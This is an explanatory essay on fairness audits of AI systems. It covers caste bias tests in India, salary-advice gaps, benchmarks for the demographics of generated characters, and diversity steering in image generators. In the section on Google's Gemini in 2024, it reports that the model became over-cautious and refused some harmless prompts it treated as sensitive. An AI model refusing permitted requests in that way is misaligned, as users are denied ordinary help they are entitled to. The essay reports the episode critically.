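An auditor who adds caste to the list still has to learn each applicant's caste. Bhatt, Dev and colleagues (2022) point out in *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP*, a study of language software in India, that there are thousands of caste identities and no authoritative list. India also has no large public resource linking names to groups, like the US census data on surnames and race. The Indian census last counted every caste in 1931, although the government has said the next one, due in 2027, will do so again.

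Auditors without such data usually fall back on surnames, which often indicate caste in India. An unreliable proxy makes a disparity look smaller. Suppose that in the example the auditor's surname list identifies only 50 of the 100 Dalits and wrongly includes 50 of the 200 other Hindus. If the tool does not use surnames, it will have shortlisted 10 of those 50 Dalits and 25 of the 50 others, so the "Dalit" rate appears to be 35 per cent. Among the remaining 200 Hindus it will have shortlisted 85, or 42.5 per cent. The ratio is now 0.82, so a tool whose true ratio is 0.4 passes the four-fifths rule.

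Other proxies also become less reliable when used in a different place. In the United States, a postcode often reveals race because of past segregation. Many Indian postcodes contain both slums and expensive houses, as Sambasivan and colleagues note, so they reveal less about their residents. Owning a motorbike suggests wealth in a village but not in Mumbai.

Even gender can be hard to record correctly. Indian women often borrow phones from relatives, so a system that treats one phone number as one person will mix up their behaviour with someone else's. In door-to-door surveys, the male head of the household often answers for the women, and the surveyor records his answers as theirs. One interviewee had studied women who took out loans in the names of male relatives because they expected the credit score to count against them. If these women repay, the lender credits the men. A comparison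 of approval rates by sex will also be wrong, and no statistical correction within the dataset can detect the error.

People missing from the data pose a separate problem. When Sambasivan and colleagues wrote, about half of India's population had no internet access, and those without it were mainly women, rural communities and Adivasis. Some lending apps judged applicants by behavior such as whether they phoned their parents daily, kept more than 58 contacts or played car-racing games. A parity test on such an app's applicants could show perfect parity, but it would not cover people who had no smartphone to apply with.

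### Who acts on the result

Interviewees also doubted that a failed test would change anything. One said that when a central server determines who receives welfare, people whose payments stop do not know what went wrong or whom to ask. Local officials and front-line workers used to give these people some help, but automated systems had removed those workers and officials. Another interviewee described a blind passenger who wanted to pay for a ride electronically. The driver insisted on cash and drove off, and the passenger had no way to report it.

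Officials' confidence in the technology makes it even harder to complain. After police in Delhi used facial recognition to help arrest protesters in 2020, officials defended the system in a statement: "This is a software. It does not see faith." An algorithm that has no data on religion can still produce more false matches for one religious group than another, but a person wrongly matched would need access to the system's records to show this. Interviewees said that researchers and civil society seldom got such access.

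India also has no general statute, comparable to Title VII, against caste discrimination by private employers, although it reserves places for disadvantaged groups in public employment and higher education. The employer in the example could therefore learn that its ratio was 0.4 and change nothing. Sambasivan and colleagues conclude that adapting a model's fairness to India without changing its surroundings can be "window dressing". This argument is persuasive about enforcement but weaker as an objection to testing, since activists who want a law or a complaints procedure will find it easier to argue for one with figures.

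### Tests of caste bias in models

Researchers have since built many of the tests that were lacking in 2021. Most use invented people, which avoids the problem of finding out real people's caste. Researchers write one prompt, change only the caste label or the name, and compare the model's answers.

Bhatt and colleagues used this method on a popular program that rated sentences as positive or negative. They took English sentences from Indian news and magazine articles and swapped one identity term for another. The words "Dalit" and "OBC" (Other Backward Classes, a legal category of disadvantaged castes) lowered the program's ratings. In a second test, they compared MuRIL with a language model trained on less Indian text. They counted how many of each model's word choices depended on whether a sentence contained a man's or a woman's name. MuRIL seemed less biased when they used 300 American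 names, but 300 Indian names showed that it had learned more stereotypes than the other model, which an auditor using only the American names would have missed.

Findings for newer models are mixed. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) tests 11 models with questions that describe people by characteristics associated with a group instead of naming the group. Some questions cannot be answered from the text, so a stereotyped answer is a guess. On these questions, open-weight models, which anyone can download, had their highest average bias score on caste, at 0.60, and their lowest on gender. A score of 0 means no lean towards the stereotype. Two closed models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had lower caste scores of 0.23 and 0.15. When the text did contain the answer, the caste scores fell to between 0.03 and 0.14.

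In hiring, by contrast, *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found no statistically significant difference in scores or shortlisting between applicants with surnames from the Scheduled Castes and Tribes and applicants with other surnames. The study had four open-weight models score résumés for 14 Indian jobs, using 80 versions of each résumé, half with men's first names and half with women's. Individual pairs of names still received very different scores. For one computing job, a model gave "Pooja Nadar" and "Pooja Duraisamy" 85 each for the full résumé, but 55 and 78 when two required qualifications were missing. Some gaps ran the other way, so they cancelled out in the average, but an applicant who loses 23 points because of a surname still has a grievance.

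Roy and colleagues also report that earlier Indian studies disagree, with one finding that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often and another finding no effect of names in interview transcripts. In their own tests, all four models chose the stronger of two candidates much more often when that candidate's résumé came second. A caste test that always put the Dalit name first could therefore appear to show discrimination when the model was only favoring the second résumé.

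*ImplicitBBQ* and the hiring study both tested GPT-OSS-120B. The model had a caste bias score of 0.41 when the question named the castes but gave no basis for an answer, yet it showed no overall surname effect when judging a detailed résumé. Models may rely on caste mainly when they have little other information, or they may react more to caste labels than to surnames. These two tests cannot distinguish between the explanations.

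Advice on pay is a more open-ended task. Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026), in *RupeeBias*, asked nine models what salary, raise or fee an Indian technology worker should expect or ask for. The 39,150 prompts covered 87 identities, 24 of them castes, in English and in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. For each pair of otherwise identical prompts with answers *S*ₐ and *S*ᵦ, they calculated

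gap = |*S*ₐ − *S*ᵦ| / ((*S*ₐ + *S*ᵦ) / 2) × 100

If a model suggests 900,000 rupees to one user and 1,100,000 to another, the gap is 20 per cent. The gap averaged 20.2 per cent across all models and identities, ranging from 8.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash to 37.9 per cent for Sarvam 105B. An Indian company developed Sarvam 105B, so local development does not guarantee even treatment.

Because the formula ignores which answer is higher, the headline figure counts arbitrary fluctuation along with consistent prejudice. Nair and colleagues therefore also measured whether a model kept ranking the same groups high and low, on a scale from 0 (no agreement between rankings) to 1 (complete agreement). The highest average for any model was 0.34, so there was a real pattern, but much of the variation did not consistently favour any group. For most models the largest gaps, exceeding those for caste,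 were between users from cities and users from smaller towns or villages, a distinction that few Western tests include.

Telling a model to disregard caste may not stop caste from affecting its judgments. In *Sima AIunty* (2026), a study of AI matchmaking, models judged possible spouses from the viewpoint of a traditional family. Their judgments still differed by caste when they were instructed to ignore caste labels. For a Llama model, the instruction reduced the advantage of a same-caste match, but the model still favoured matches between castes closer in rank. Because the role invites some of this behaviour, the result is better evidence of how well such instructions work than of what a model would do unprompted.

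### Keeping the test and changing the categories

In *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?*, Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues (2026) argue that fairness tests apply Western notions of equity, use Western demographic categories and often treat the majority group's results as the standard for everyone else. Makers of a system that passes these tests can then sell it worldwide as "unbiased". They want affected communities to help write the tests and to be able to refuse an AI system altogether.

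It is a position paper and offers no new data. Its argument about categories hardly needs any, given the evidence from India. But that argument does not show that parity itself is a Western value, because the formula compares groups without specifying which ones. If caste is used instead of race, the tool in the example fails immediately. *RupeeBias* makes this kind of substitution in practice, applying a method familiar from American audits to Indian identities.

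India's constitution has allowed group quotas, called reservations, since 1950, and nearly everyone whom Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed brought them up as a model for algorithmic fairness. A reservation differs from statistical parity. It sets aside a share of places for a group, usually guided by the group's share of the population, whereas parity equalises success rates among applicants. The central government reserves 15 per cent of its posts for Scheduled Castes. If that rule applied to the 160 places in the example, Dalits would get at least 24, compared with the 20 the tool gives them and the 40 that parity requires.

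Someone still has to decide how finely to divide the categories. "Dalit" covers many communities, some much better off than others, and a tool could favour the better-off ones and still satisfy parity for Dalits as a whole. India's Supreme Court recognised a similar problem in 2024, when it allowed states to subdivide the Scheduled Castes for quotas. Recording caste is also risky, since an employer that holds the data to check for discrimination can use it to discriminate. Having an independent auditor hold the data separately would reduce that risk.

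Outsiders may also lack the knowledge to write a good test. Bhatt and colleagues had six Indian annotators from different regions judge which associations were common stereotypes. This worked for region and religion, but the results for caste were unreliable, possibly because the annotators were unfamiliar with the lives of the groups concerned. On this point Barcomb and colleagues are right that participation matters and that being from the same country is not enough.

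Surveys could show whether people outside the West want something other than parity, but so far they show little. Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, designed a survey in Bangla and English about ride-sharing, beauty filters, targeted advertising, educational recommendations and AI assistants. They aimed to recruit 450 to 500 people in Bangladesh, and describe the participants as mainly university students. They published before they had finished collecting answers, so they report impressions without figures. Participants reportedly worried about bias and wanted transparency and control over the systems they used. Western research also finds these concerns, and without a comparison group elsewhere the survey cannot show that Bangladeshis understand fairness differently.

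### Whether judgments of fairness vary

Better evidence of variation comes from experiments with children. In *Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere* (2015), Marie Schäfer, Daniel Haun and Michael Tomasello had pairs of children work together for rewards and then divide them. German children shared in proportion to each child's contribution. Samburu children, from a Kenyan herding people among whom elders hold authority, ignored contribution. Hai||om children, from a Namibian people with an egalitarian tradition who live partly by hunting and gathering, divided the rewards most equally, giving merit only a small role.

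Another experiment from 2015, *The Ontogeny of Fairness in Seven Societies*, let a child accept or reject an unequal division of sweets with a peer. Rejection left both with nothing. Children in all seven societies came to reject divisions that gave them less. Older children in three of them, Canada, the United States and Uganda, also rejected divisions that gave them more. Sambasivan and colleagues cite the study as evidence that rejecting a larger share is more prevalent in the West, which is true but leaves out Uganda. Rejecting a smaller share looks much closer to universal.

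These findings support descriptive relativism, the claim that moral beliefs differ between societies. They do not establish moral relativism, the stronger claim that what is right or fair depends on a society's standards, because people can disagree about a question that has a correct answer. The children may not even have disagreed about principles. Where a family's food depends on luck in hunting, equal shares protect everyone against a bad week, and a German child in the same position might come to favour equal shares for that reason.

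Caste shows the difficulty with letting local belief decide what is fair. B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit jurist who led the drafting of India's constitution, condemned caste in the 1930s, when most of Indian society accepted it. If the majority's standards determine what is fair, he was wrong at the time and could become right only by persuading enough people. A relativist can answer that the standards of Ambedkar's own movement are the ones that count, but then India has no single standard to which a developer could adapt a test. Indians also disagree about remedies, as the large protests in 1990 against extending reservations showed.

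Relativists have one better argument, which is that if well-informed people in many societies still disagreed after long reflection, that would be some evidence that no single answer exists. Experiments on how children divide sweets fall far short of showing such disagreement, but they do give developers reason to doubt that users share an intuition held by everyone in the office. People will lose trust in a system they regard as unfair, whether or not they are right. Critics of caste bias don't need relativism, because they think discrimination against Dalits is wrong even where it is customary.

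### What the EU requires of data

The EU's AI Act defines neither bias nor fairness, as Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide*. International technical standards define fairness as treatment that respects "established facts, beliefs and norms" and does not stem from favouritism or unjust discrimination. These two requirements conflict when an established norm is itself discriminatory.

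The Act is more specific about data. Article 10 covers high-risk systems that learn from data, including most software for ranking job applicants or scoring people's credit. Training and testing data must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires. The Act presumes that a system meets this requirement if it was trained and tested on data that reflect that setting. A company selling a hiring tool in Slovakia therefore could not rely on American résumés alone. It would have to consider whether the tool works for Roma applicants, since an American dataset probably has no category for them.

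Europe also lacks data on some groups. French law, for example, forbids collecting data on ethnic origin, with some exceptions. The EU's AI Act lets developers process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under safeguards that include deleting the data afterwards. It does not require statistical parity or any other measure of fairness.

When the Act passed in 2024, these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, so developers need to check which date is in force. The duties generally apply only to systems that are sold or used in the EU, or whose output is used there. An Indian company that screens Indian applicants for jobs in India has no duties to them under the Act, even if it bought the tool from a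 European developer.

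## Which proportions generated characters should match

Auditing a chatbot that invents people requires proportions to compare the characters with, whereas an auditor of a hiring tool who has a list of groups can compare their success rates with each other. It is unclear where the proportions for characters should come from. Zheng and colleagues asked each of six leading language models 30 times to create a chief executive in the United States, and between 77 and 100 per cent of the characters were women, depending on the model. That share could be compared with the share of women among American chief executives (33.0 per cent), their share among American residents (49.8 per cent) or an equal split between two categories (50 per cent). One can also argue that fiction need not match any figure.

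Every model overshot all three figures, but the auditor's choice among them matters when someone tries to correct the result. A developer who reduced the share of women to 50 per cent would meet one standard exactly but miss another by 17 points.

Statistical parity cannot determine which proportions generated characters should match, because it compares decisions about real people who already belong to groups, and an invented executive has no gender until the model writes one. Zheng and colleagues examine thirteen standard criteria and find that none of them yields a target for invented people. For example, a model given a prompt that doesn't mention gender automatically satisfies fairness through unawareness, even if every executive it invents is a woman.

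As with the wedding pictures, no single character is a mistake. Only the run of 30 raises a question.

### Four choices behind a target

Zheng and colleagues derive the targets for their test, AP-Bench, through four choices that they think every auditor makes, usually without saying so.

An auditor first has to say what the model is distributing. A model that invents characters distributes the chance of being imagined in a role, as a bank distributes loans. AP-Bench counts one main character per output. It covers ordinary present-day characters, and a historical reconstruction or a simulated workforce might need a different target because its purpose is different.

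The auditor then has to decide which population the characters should match. The phrase "a CEO in the United States" suggests two, US residents and US chief executives. Zheng and colleagues choose the residents. They assume that a character set in a country represents its public, so treating some of that public as incompatible with the role needs a reason. They reject current chief executives as the standard because that group's make-up reflects schooling, promotion and discrimination as well as ability, and the figures do not show how much each contributes. They would accept the workforce figures if the stated aim were to reproduce a workforce.

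AP-Bench gives every resident the same weight, so each group's target is its share of the population. These targets are the same for every job, whether the character is a cleaner or a doctor.

Last, the auditor needs population data. AP-Bench uses United Nations estimates for sex and mostly censuses and surveys for race, religion and sexual orientation, and it keeps each country's own categories. It gives no score where no source is good enough. China has a target for sex only, and five of the twelve places have one for race or ethnicity.

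The argument depends mostly on choosing residents as the reference population. That choice is open to the same kind of objection that Zheng and colleagues raise against using the workforce, because borders, migration rules and census categories are also products of history. They concede this and reply that living in a country, unlike being a chief executive, doesn't depend on having won the job. This explains why the two populations differ, but it doesn't prove that fiction should match a census, which they leave as a premise that others may reject. A publisher writing for an Arabic-speaking audience, for instance, might reasonably choose to match that audience instead.

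Even with a chosen target, calling a gap unfair requires two more premises. The first is that unfairness, for this kind of output, is distance from the best-justified target. Someone who cares mainly that no group disappears would reject that premise and set a minimum for each group. The second is that the measured gap is a good enough estimate of the real one. This assumes that 30 outputs are enough to estimate a model's long-run behavior, that the census describes the right public, and that nobody has overlooked a better target. Generating more stories helps only with the first of these assumptions. Zheng and colleagues therefore report how far the models diverge from their targets without concluding whether those gaps are unfair.

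### Measuring the distance

AP-Bench measures the gap with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of shares, *p* for the outputs and *q* for the target. It relies on entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of shares is spread:

H(*p*) = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

For two categories, entropy is 0 when everyone falls into one of them and 1 when they split evenly. Let *m* be the average of *p* and *q*, category by category. The divergence is then

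JSD(*p*, *q*) = H(*m*) − ½[H(*p*) + H(*q*)]

It is 0 when outputs and target are identical and 1 when they have no category in common.

If 90 per cent of the chief executives a model generates are women and the target is 50/50, the average of the outputs and the target is 70 per cent women and 30 per cent men. The entropies are 0.881 for the average, 0.469 for the outputs and 1 for the target, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.881 − ½(0.469 + 1), or about 0.15. If the target is instead 33 per cent women and 67 per cent men, the average is 61.5/38.5 and the divergence is 0.961 − ½(0.469 + 0.915), or about 0.27. Changing the target nearly doubles the divergence even though the outputs are the same.

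The population target of 49.8 per cent also gives about 0.15. So for gender, the choice between equal shares and population shares hardly matters in most countries, and the real dispute is whether to use either of them or workforce shares. For race and religion, equal shares and population shares differ widely.

Hao and colleagues use entropy alone as their diversity score, so they don't have to choose a population to match. The outputs in the example would score 0.469, and a developer could require a minimum such as 0.8. But a model whose executives were 90 per cent men would also score 0.469, so the score doesn't distinguish an exaggerated stereotype from an overcorrection. It also has an implicit target, because entropy is highest when all categories have equal shares.

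### What AP-Bench found

The benchmark contains 51,840 outputs. Each of the six models wrote 30 for every combination of twelve places, six roles, two formats (a short story or a character sketch) and two kinds of prompt. The roles were doctor, nurse, engineer, teacher, chief executive and cleaner. One kind of prompt required the model to state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, without specifying what they should be. The other did not mention demographic traits.

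With the plain prompts, only gender was mentioned often enough to score. Divergence from the population ranged from 0.116 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.291 for GPT-5.6, on a scale where a model whose characters were all women would score about 0.31. Zheng and colleagues keep gender out of their main result because gender in a story differs from sex in population statistics.

The main result is the average of the scores for race, religion and sexual orientation under the prompts that required all four traits. It ranges from 0.508 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.606 for Qwen3.7-Max. Scores this large cannot be due to chance, since a model that matched the population exactly would have scored at most about 0.03 with samples this small.

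The average obscures large differences between traits. Scores run from 0.231 to 0.344 for religion and from 0.380 to 0.599 for race, but from 0.776 to 0.933 for sexual orientation. At least 94 per cent of adults in the surveys behind those targets describe themselves as straight, so scores this high mean that the models rarely made a character straight. The prompt may be partly responsible, because a writer told to mention a character's orientation may well pick one that seems worth mentioning. Zheng and colleagues warn against reading these results as the models' spontaneous habits. In a separate experiment, asking for one trait at a time instead of four changed which values the models chose, by an amount that varied between models.

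The proportions can also change with the language of the prompt. In a preliminary run with a DeepSeek model, 68 per cent of characters were women when the prompts were in English and 43 per cent when the same prompts were in Chinese. A company that tunes its model to a target in English cannot assume that the model will meet it in other languages.

Zheng and colleagues then rescored the same outputs against equal shares for every category. The models' overall scores fell only slightly, to between 0.462 and 0.558, because rises and falls in individual scores mostly cancelled out. The score for an individual combination of trait, place, role and format moved by 0.279 to 0.355 on average, depending on the model. With a pass mark of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, between 12.8 and 40.0 per cent of the results switched between pass and fail, in both directions. The team also tried blends of the two targets,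 and every model scored best with roughly one-third population shares and two-thirds equal shares. Nobody has proposed that blend as a standard of fairness, but a company that wanted a flattering score could find a reason to adopt it, so an auditor should state the target before seeing the outputs.

### Equal people or equal categories

If every category should get an equal share, each group's target depends on how the auditor divides the categories. AP-Bench uses seven categories for religion in India. The table compares each group's share of residents with its target under those seven categories, and then under eight, with Christians split into Catholics and other Christians.

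| Religion in India | Share of residents | Seven equal categories | Christians split in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindu | 79.4% | 14.3% | 12.5% |
| Muslim | 15.2% | 14.3% | 12.5% |
| Christian | 2.2% | 14.3% | 25.0% |
| Other religions | 2.5% | 14.3% | 12.5% |
| Buddhist | 0.7% | 14.3% | 12.5% |
| Jewish | under 0.1% | 14.3% | 12.5% |
| No religion | under 0.1% | 14.3% | 12.5% |

With equal categories, splitting Christians into Catholics and other Christians raises the Christian target from one character in seven to one in four, even though India's population has not changed. Under a population target, the two groups would divide the Christians' 2.2 per cent between them, and every other group's share would stay the same. Equal categories also give India's few thousand Jews as many fictional characters as its billion or so Hindus, which is extremely unequal per person.

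One problem with population targets is that they differ from place to place. Indonesia's population is 87.0 per cent Muslim and 1.6 per cent Hindu. The Hindu shares of India and Indonesia are 78 points apart, so a model that used one figure for both countries would be at least 39 points wrong in one of them. World population shares would fit neither country. OpenAI's 2022 change to DALL·E 2 aimed to reflect the diversity of the world's population, which makes sense for a prompt that names no place but not for "a teacher in Jakarta". Using equal shares worldwide would be consistent, but about one in seven generated Indonesian teachers would be Jewish.

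### The case for each target

The best argument for the workforce target is that people use models to learn what the world is like. Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, liken a model that misstates who does a job to one that gets other facts wrong. If 92 per cent of dental assistants are women, a model that implies an even split misinforms its users. Shrestha and Srinivasan add that computer scientists tend to treat any departure from 50/50 as bias, whereas psychologists would regard a model that matches reality as accurate.

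Researchers measured the probabilities that several Llama and Qwen models assigned to sentences linking gendered words to jobs, and compared the results with both equal gender shares and the actual shares in the American workforce. The smaller of two Llama models that they examined closely had a bias score of 0.0004 against equal shares and 0.123 against the workforce, so someone who read only the first figure would call it unbiased. However, these scores come from short template sentences, and a model that assigns "he" and "she" about equal probability there may still make nearly every nurse in its stories a woman.

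The workforce target makes sense when the output is meant to stand in for real workers. Companies generate personas, which are profiles of imaginary users, to help design products. A firm that designs uniforms for nurses would be badly served if half its personas were men. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 1.5 million personas from four models, covering 41 American occupations, with workforce data. DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium gave every persona in a typical occupation the same gender. All four models made housekeepers almost exclusively Hispanic, although only about half are. Averaged across occupations and models, the share of black workers was 9 percentage points too low, which nearly removed them from many jobs. Matching the workforce would make these personas more diverse as well as more realistic.

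van der Linden and colleagues nevertheless treat the workforce figures as a baseline and not as an ideal. They draw on an earlier audit of image search that distinguished three models of representation: results can mirror reality, exaggerate it or balance the groups. Results that mirror an unequal job market can make the inequality look natural. People who never see anyone like themselves in a profession are also less likely to imagine joining it, and research on role models who defy stereotypes finds that they raise motivation and confidence. Much of that research concerns real people, so it is a guess that characters in chatbot stories have the same effect. If they do, a model that shows more women as engineers than there are may be doing some good. Gemini 2.5 made 78 per cent of its engineers women, compared with 15 per cent in the workforce data.

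Under a workforce target, the same pattern of output can also look acceptable for one job and not for another. Suppose nine nurses in ten are women. A model that writes only female nurses has a divergence of 0.05 from the workforce and 0.31 from equal shares. If the same model writes only female engineers, its divergence from a workforce with 15 per cent women is 0.68. By the workforce standard, the model has a serious problem with engineers and almost none with nurses, even though a boy who reads its nurse stories will never read about a male nurse.

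The population target avoids this by ignoring the job, and it suits open-ended fiction better. It doesn't imply that half of all nurses are men, only that a man is as fit a subject for a story about nursing as a woman. But small groups may rarely appear. Muslims are 1.2 per cent of the American population in AP-Bench's data, so a user who asked a perfectly calibrated model for ten American characters would have an 89 per cent chance of getting no Muslims. Defenders of equal shares are right that this can make a group invisible to the ordinary user, and a careers brochure with ten pictures may have good reason to show a wider range of people than a proportional sample would include. It doesn't follow that every category should get the same share in every story. A minimum for each group would address the problem more directly, but someone would have to decide which groups it covers, how high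 it is and which other groups' shares to reduce.

Zheng and colleagues apply the same demand to corrective targets, which deliberately show a disadvantaged group more often than its numbers would suggest. One way to build such a target is to multiply each group's population share *P* by a weight *w* and rescale so that the shares add up to 1:

corrected share of group *a* = *wₐPₐ* / Σ *w_bP_b*

If a group makes up 10 per cent of the population and gets a weight of 3, while everyone else keeps a weight of 1, it will account for 0.3/1.2, or 25 per cent, of generated characters. The calculation is easy, but it gives no reason to choose 3 rather than 2 or 5. A group's small size alone cannot justify a bonus, since a small group may be powerful and a large one excluded. Zheng and colleagues rightly object to treating "more diversity" as if it specified a number, though they do not oppose correction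 itself. Many existing methods for changing who appears in images have target proportions that are never stated.

Another approach is to let users choose the proportions. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) describes a tool for image generators that lets the user pick equal shares, national or global statistics, or a custom target. The tool rewrites the prompt to fit, records the target and its sources, and measures how closely the images follow it. Nizam and Davis say that they do not determine which target is correct and that a user may choose a biased one. An advantage of their method is that outsiders can see the choice and dispute it. But most people who ask a chatbot for a story will never change the settings, so the company's default still determines what they see.

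Population shares seem the most defensible default when a prompt names a country but gives no purpose, and workforce shares when users say they want a realistic workforce. Equal shares are a reasonable fallback for gender, where they are close to population shares, but a poor one for religion.

### Right numbers, stereotyped characters

A target for how often a group appears doesn't constrain what its members do. Ten stories about chief executives could meet a 50/50 gender target even if every man wins over a hostile board by himself and every woman succeeds because a mentor steps in.

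Stereotypes can also survive in how a model matches people with jobs. For *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), Chen, Zhan and colleagues had ten models write 75 story openings for each of 106 occupations and inferred each main character's gender from the name. At least 80 per cent of the characters were women in 35 occupations, and at least 80 per cent were men in only five. The researchers then ranked the occupations from most male to most female and compared this ranking with one from American workforce data and another from a 2003 study in which people rated how masculine or feminine each job seemed. All ten models' rankings agreed more closely with the ratings than with the workforce data. The models had added women to almost every occupation but largely kept the stereotyped order.

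The difference was small for some models. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, GPT-4o scored 0.57 against the ratings and 0.54 against the workforce, and Gemma 2 27B scored 0.72 and 0.62. These models are old now, but the finding shows a weakness in any average taken across jobs. A model could make every doctor, engineer and chief executive a man and every nurse, teacher and cleaner a woman, and half of its characters would still be women. AP-Bench would catch this because it scores each role separately, but it does not examine how the stories portray the characters.

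Studies of story content have found such differences for years. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of animal stories written by AI, cites earlier work in which GPT-3 described female characters mainly by their appearance and associated male characters with power. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026), which examines ageing in generated stories, points out that even a story that presents an older character warmly can have other people solve all her problems.

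Another large test varied the listener rather than the character. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models for bedtime stories, changing only whether the child was a daughter or a son, and analysed 62,873 of the stories. Those for sons contained 8.5 per cent more words from a list associated with agency, such as acting and achieving, and 6.7 per cent fewer from a list associated with warmth and relationships. Words for assertiveness were 18.9 per cent more frequent in the sons' stories, and words for sociability were 14.4 per cent less frequent.

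The effect on any one story is small. Agency words rose from about 32 to 35 per thousand, or less than half a word in a 150-word story. The word counts also matched human readers' judgements better on some dimensions than on others. A parent would probably not notice the difference in a single evening, and counting heroes and heroines would not reveal it. But it ran in the same direction in all 15 models with enough usable stories, though in one it was too small to be certain, and a child may hear hundreds of such stories.

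## When treating every group alike gives wrong answers

A company that has chosen a target for its image generator can try to meet it through diversity steering, which means changing prompts or training so that the generator shows a wider range of people. But a mix of people that suits "a doctor" doesn't suit "a medieval pope". Chatbots have a similar problem with questions about law, religion or work, where the correct answer may differ between groups.

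### How developers steer a generator

The easiest method is to rewrite the user's prompt before it reaches the image model. Some image products already use a language model to turn short requests into detailed ones. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* gives the example of "a group of pedestrians", which the software might expand to "a diverse group of pedestrians". To reach a target, the software can pick the added word at random. With a 50/50 gender target, it would add "female" to half the requests for a doctor and "male" to the other half.

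OpenAI's 2022 diversity fix for DALL·E 2 is an early case. OpenAI said that the fix worked at the system level and gave "firefighter" as an example of a prompt that would trigger it. NBC News' *No quick fix* reports that on the day of the announcement, Max Woolf, a data scientist at BuzzFeed, said the updated DALL·E 2 followed his prompts less accurately than before. Other users had the same trouble and suspected that the fix was the cause. Some technologists thought the fix was superficial. In a copy of the article on the website of America's Black Holocaust Museum, the computer scientist Kai-Wei Chang says that AI will reflect society's biases for as long as society has them.

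Rewriting prompts can also have side effects. Microsoft's *Understanding social biases through the text-to-image generation lens* reports experiments with expanded prompts, such as "a portrait of a female doctor" instead of "a portrait of a doctor". The expanded prompts mostly produced the person they specified, but sometimes made the images less varied or lower in quality.

A developer with access to the model can fine-tune it, or train it further towards a narrower goal. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, MultiMaxPO, that rewards whole batches of images. The model generates several images for one prompt, and a classifier scores how strongly each image appears to show each group. Only the highest score for each group counts towards the batch's total. A batch of doctors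 that already includes a white doctor therefore gains almost nothing from another one, but gains a lot from its first black doctor.

If *q_d* is the probability that a single image shows group *d*, and a batch contains *k* images, the expected number of groups that appear at least once is

Σ [1 − (1 − *q_d*)ᵏ]

Suppose 90 per cent of the doctors a model generates are men and 10 per cent are women. On average, a batch of four then includes 1.34 of the two genders, compared with 1.88 under an even split. For any batch of two or more, this average is highest when every group is equally likely, so equal shares are the method's built-in target.

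Onoda and colleagues tested MultiMaxPO on 200 occupation prompts kept out of training. They scored how evenly the images covered five perceived racial groups, on a scale where 1 means equal shares. According to a classifier not used in training, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score rose from 0.49 to 0.77, with no loss of image quality. The gains were smaller for a second model, FLUX.1-dev.

Neither random rewriting nor this kind of fine-tuning checks whether a prompt calls for a range of people. MultiMaxPO's formula lets a developer weight each group differently for each prompt, but the experiments used equal weights. A third method looks up facts about the subject before the model draws the image. Researchers developed it largely because of what happened to Google in 2024.

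### Gemini in February 2024

In February 2024 Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot, and three weeks later it stopped the feature from producing pictures of people. Users had asked for historical figures and received racially diverse Wehrmacht soldiers and Vikings, and female popes (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, *Beyond Overcorrection*, 2025).

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He defended the original aim because Gemini has users all over the world, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want to see a range of people. But he said that a user who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly that.

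Raghavan described two faults in Gemini. Google had tuned it to vary the people it drew, but had not accounted for prompts where variety is plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive. The faults need different remedies, since making a model more cautious to prevent bad images will lead to more refusals.

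Conservative critics saw the images as proof that Google had put ideology before accuracy, a view that a presidential order later adopted. Others objected that a picture of a black Wehrmacht soldier hides the racism of the Nazi regime. This could count as erasure under the definitions of Corvi and colleagues. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, blame the field's habit of assuming that a model is unfair whenever it treats groups differently.

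Defenders of the aim thought that Google had carried it out badly. The AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell argued in *Time* that the company should have foreseen how people would use the tool and distinguished requests for historical images from requests where showing a variety of people is welcome. Google did deliberately tune the model to show a range of people, as critics said, but nothing in its account suggests that anyone wanted the model to depict female popes.

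### What steering costs in historical accuracy

Chang and his colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, built DoFaiR to measure the problem. The benchmark, presented in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024), has 756 fact-checked tests, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each test names a historical event and a group of participants, and records which races or genders took part and which was the most common.

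GPT-4o, a language model, proposed the events and then labelled them using passages from Wikipedia. Two people checked 130 of the labels and judged about 93 per cent correct. To test an image model, the researchers ask it for the faces of representative participants, and software sorts the faces into seven racial groups or two genders. If everyone at an event was white and the image shows white, black and East Asian faces, the image correctly shows or omits five of the seven groups and scores 71 per cent.

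The researchers then added a diversity instruction to every prompt. They tried two instructions, and the table gives DALL·E 3's scores with the one stating that anyone could hold the role regardless of gender, skin colour or race.

| Prompt given to DALL·E 3 | Racial groups correct | Genders correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 64.9% | 78.4% |
| With the diversity instruction | 56.4% | 69.7% |
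| Instruction and step-by-step reasoning | 62.9% | 71.8% |
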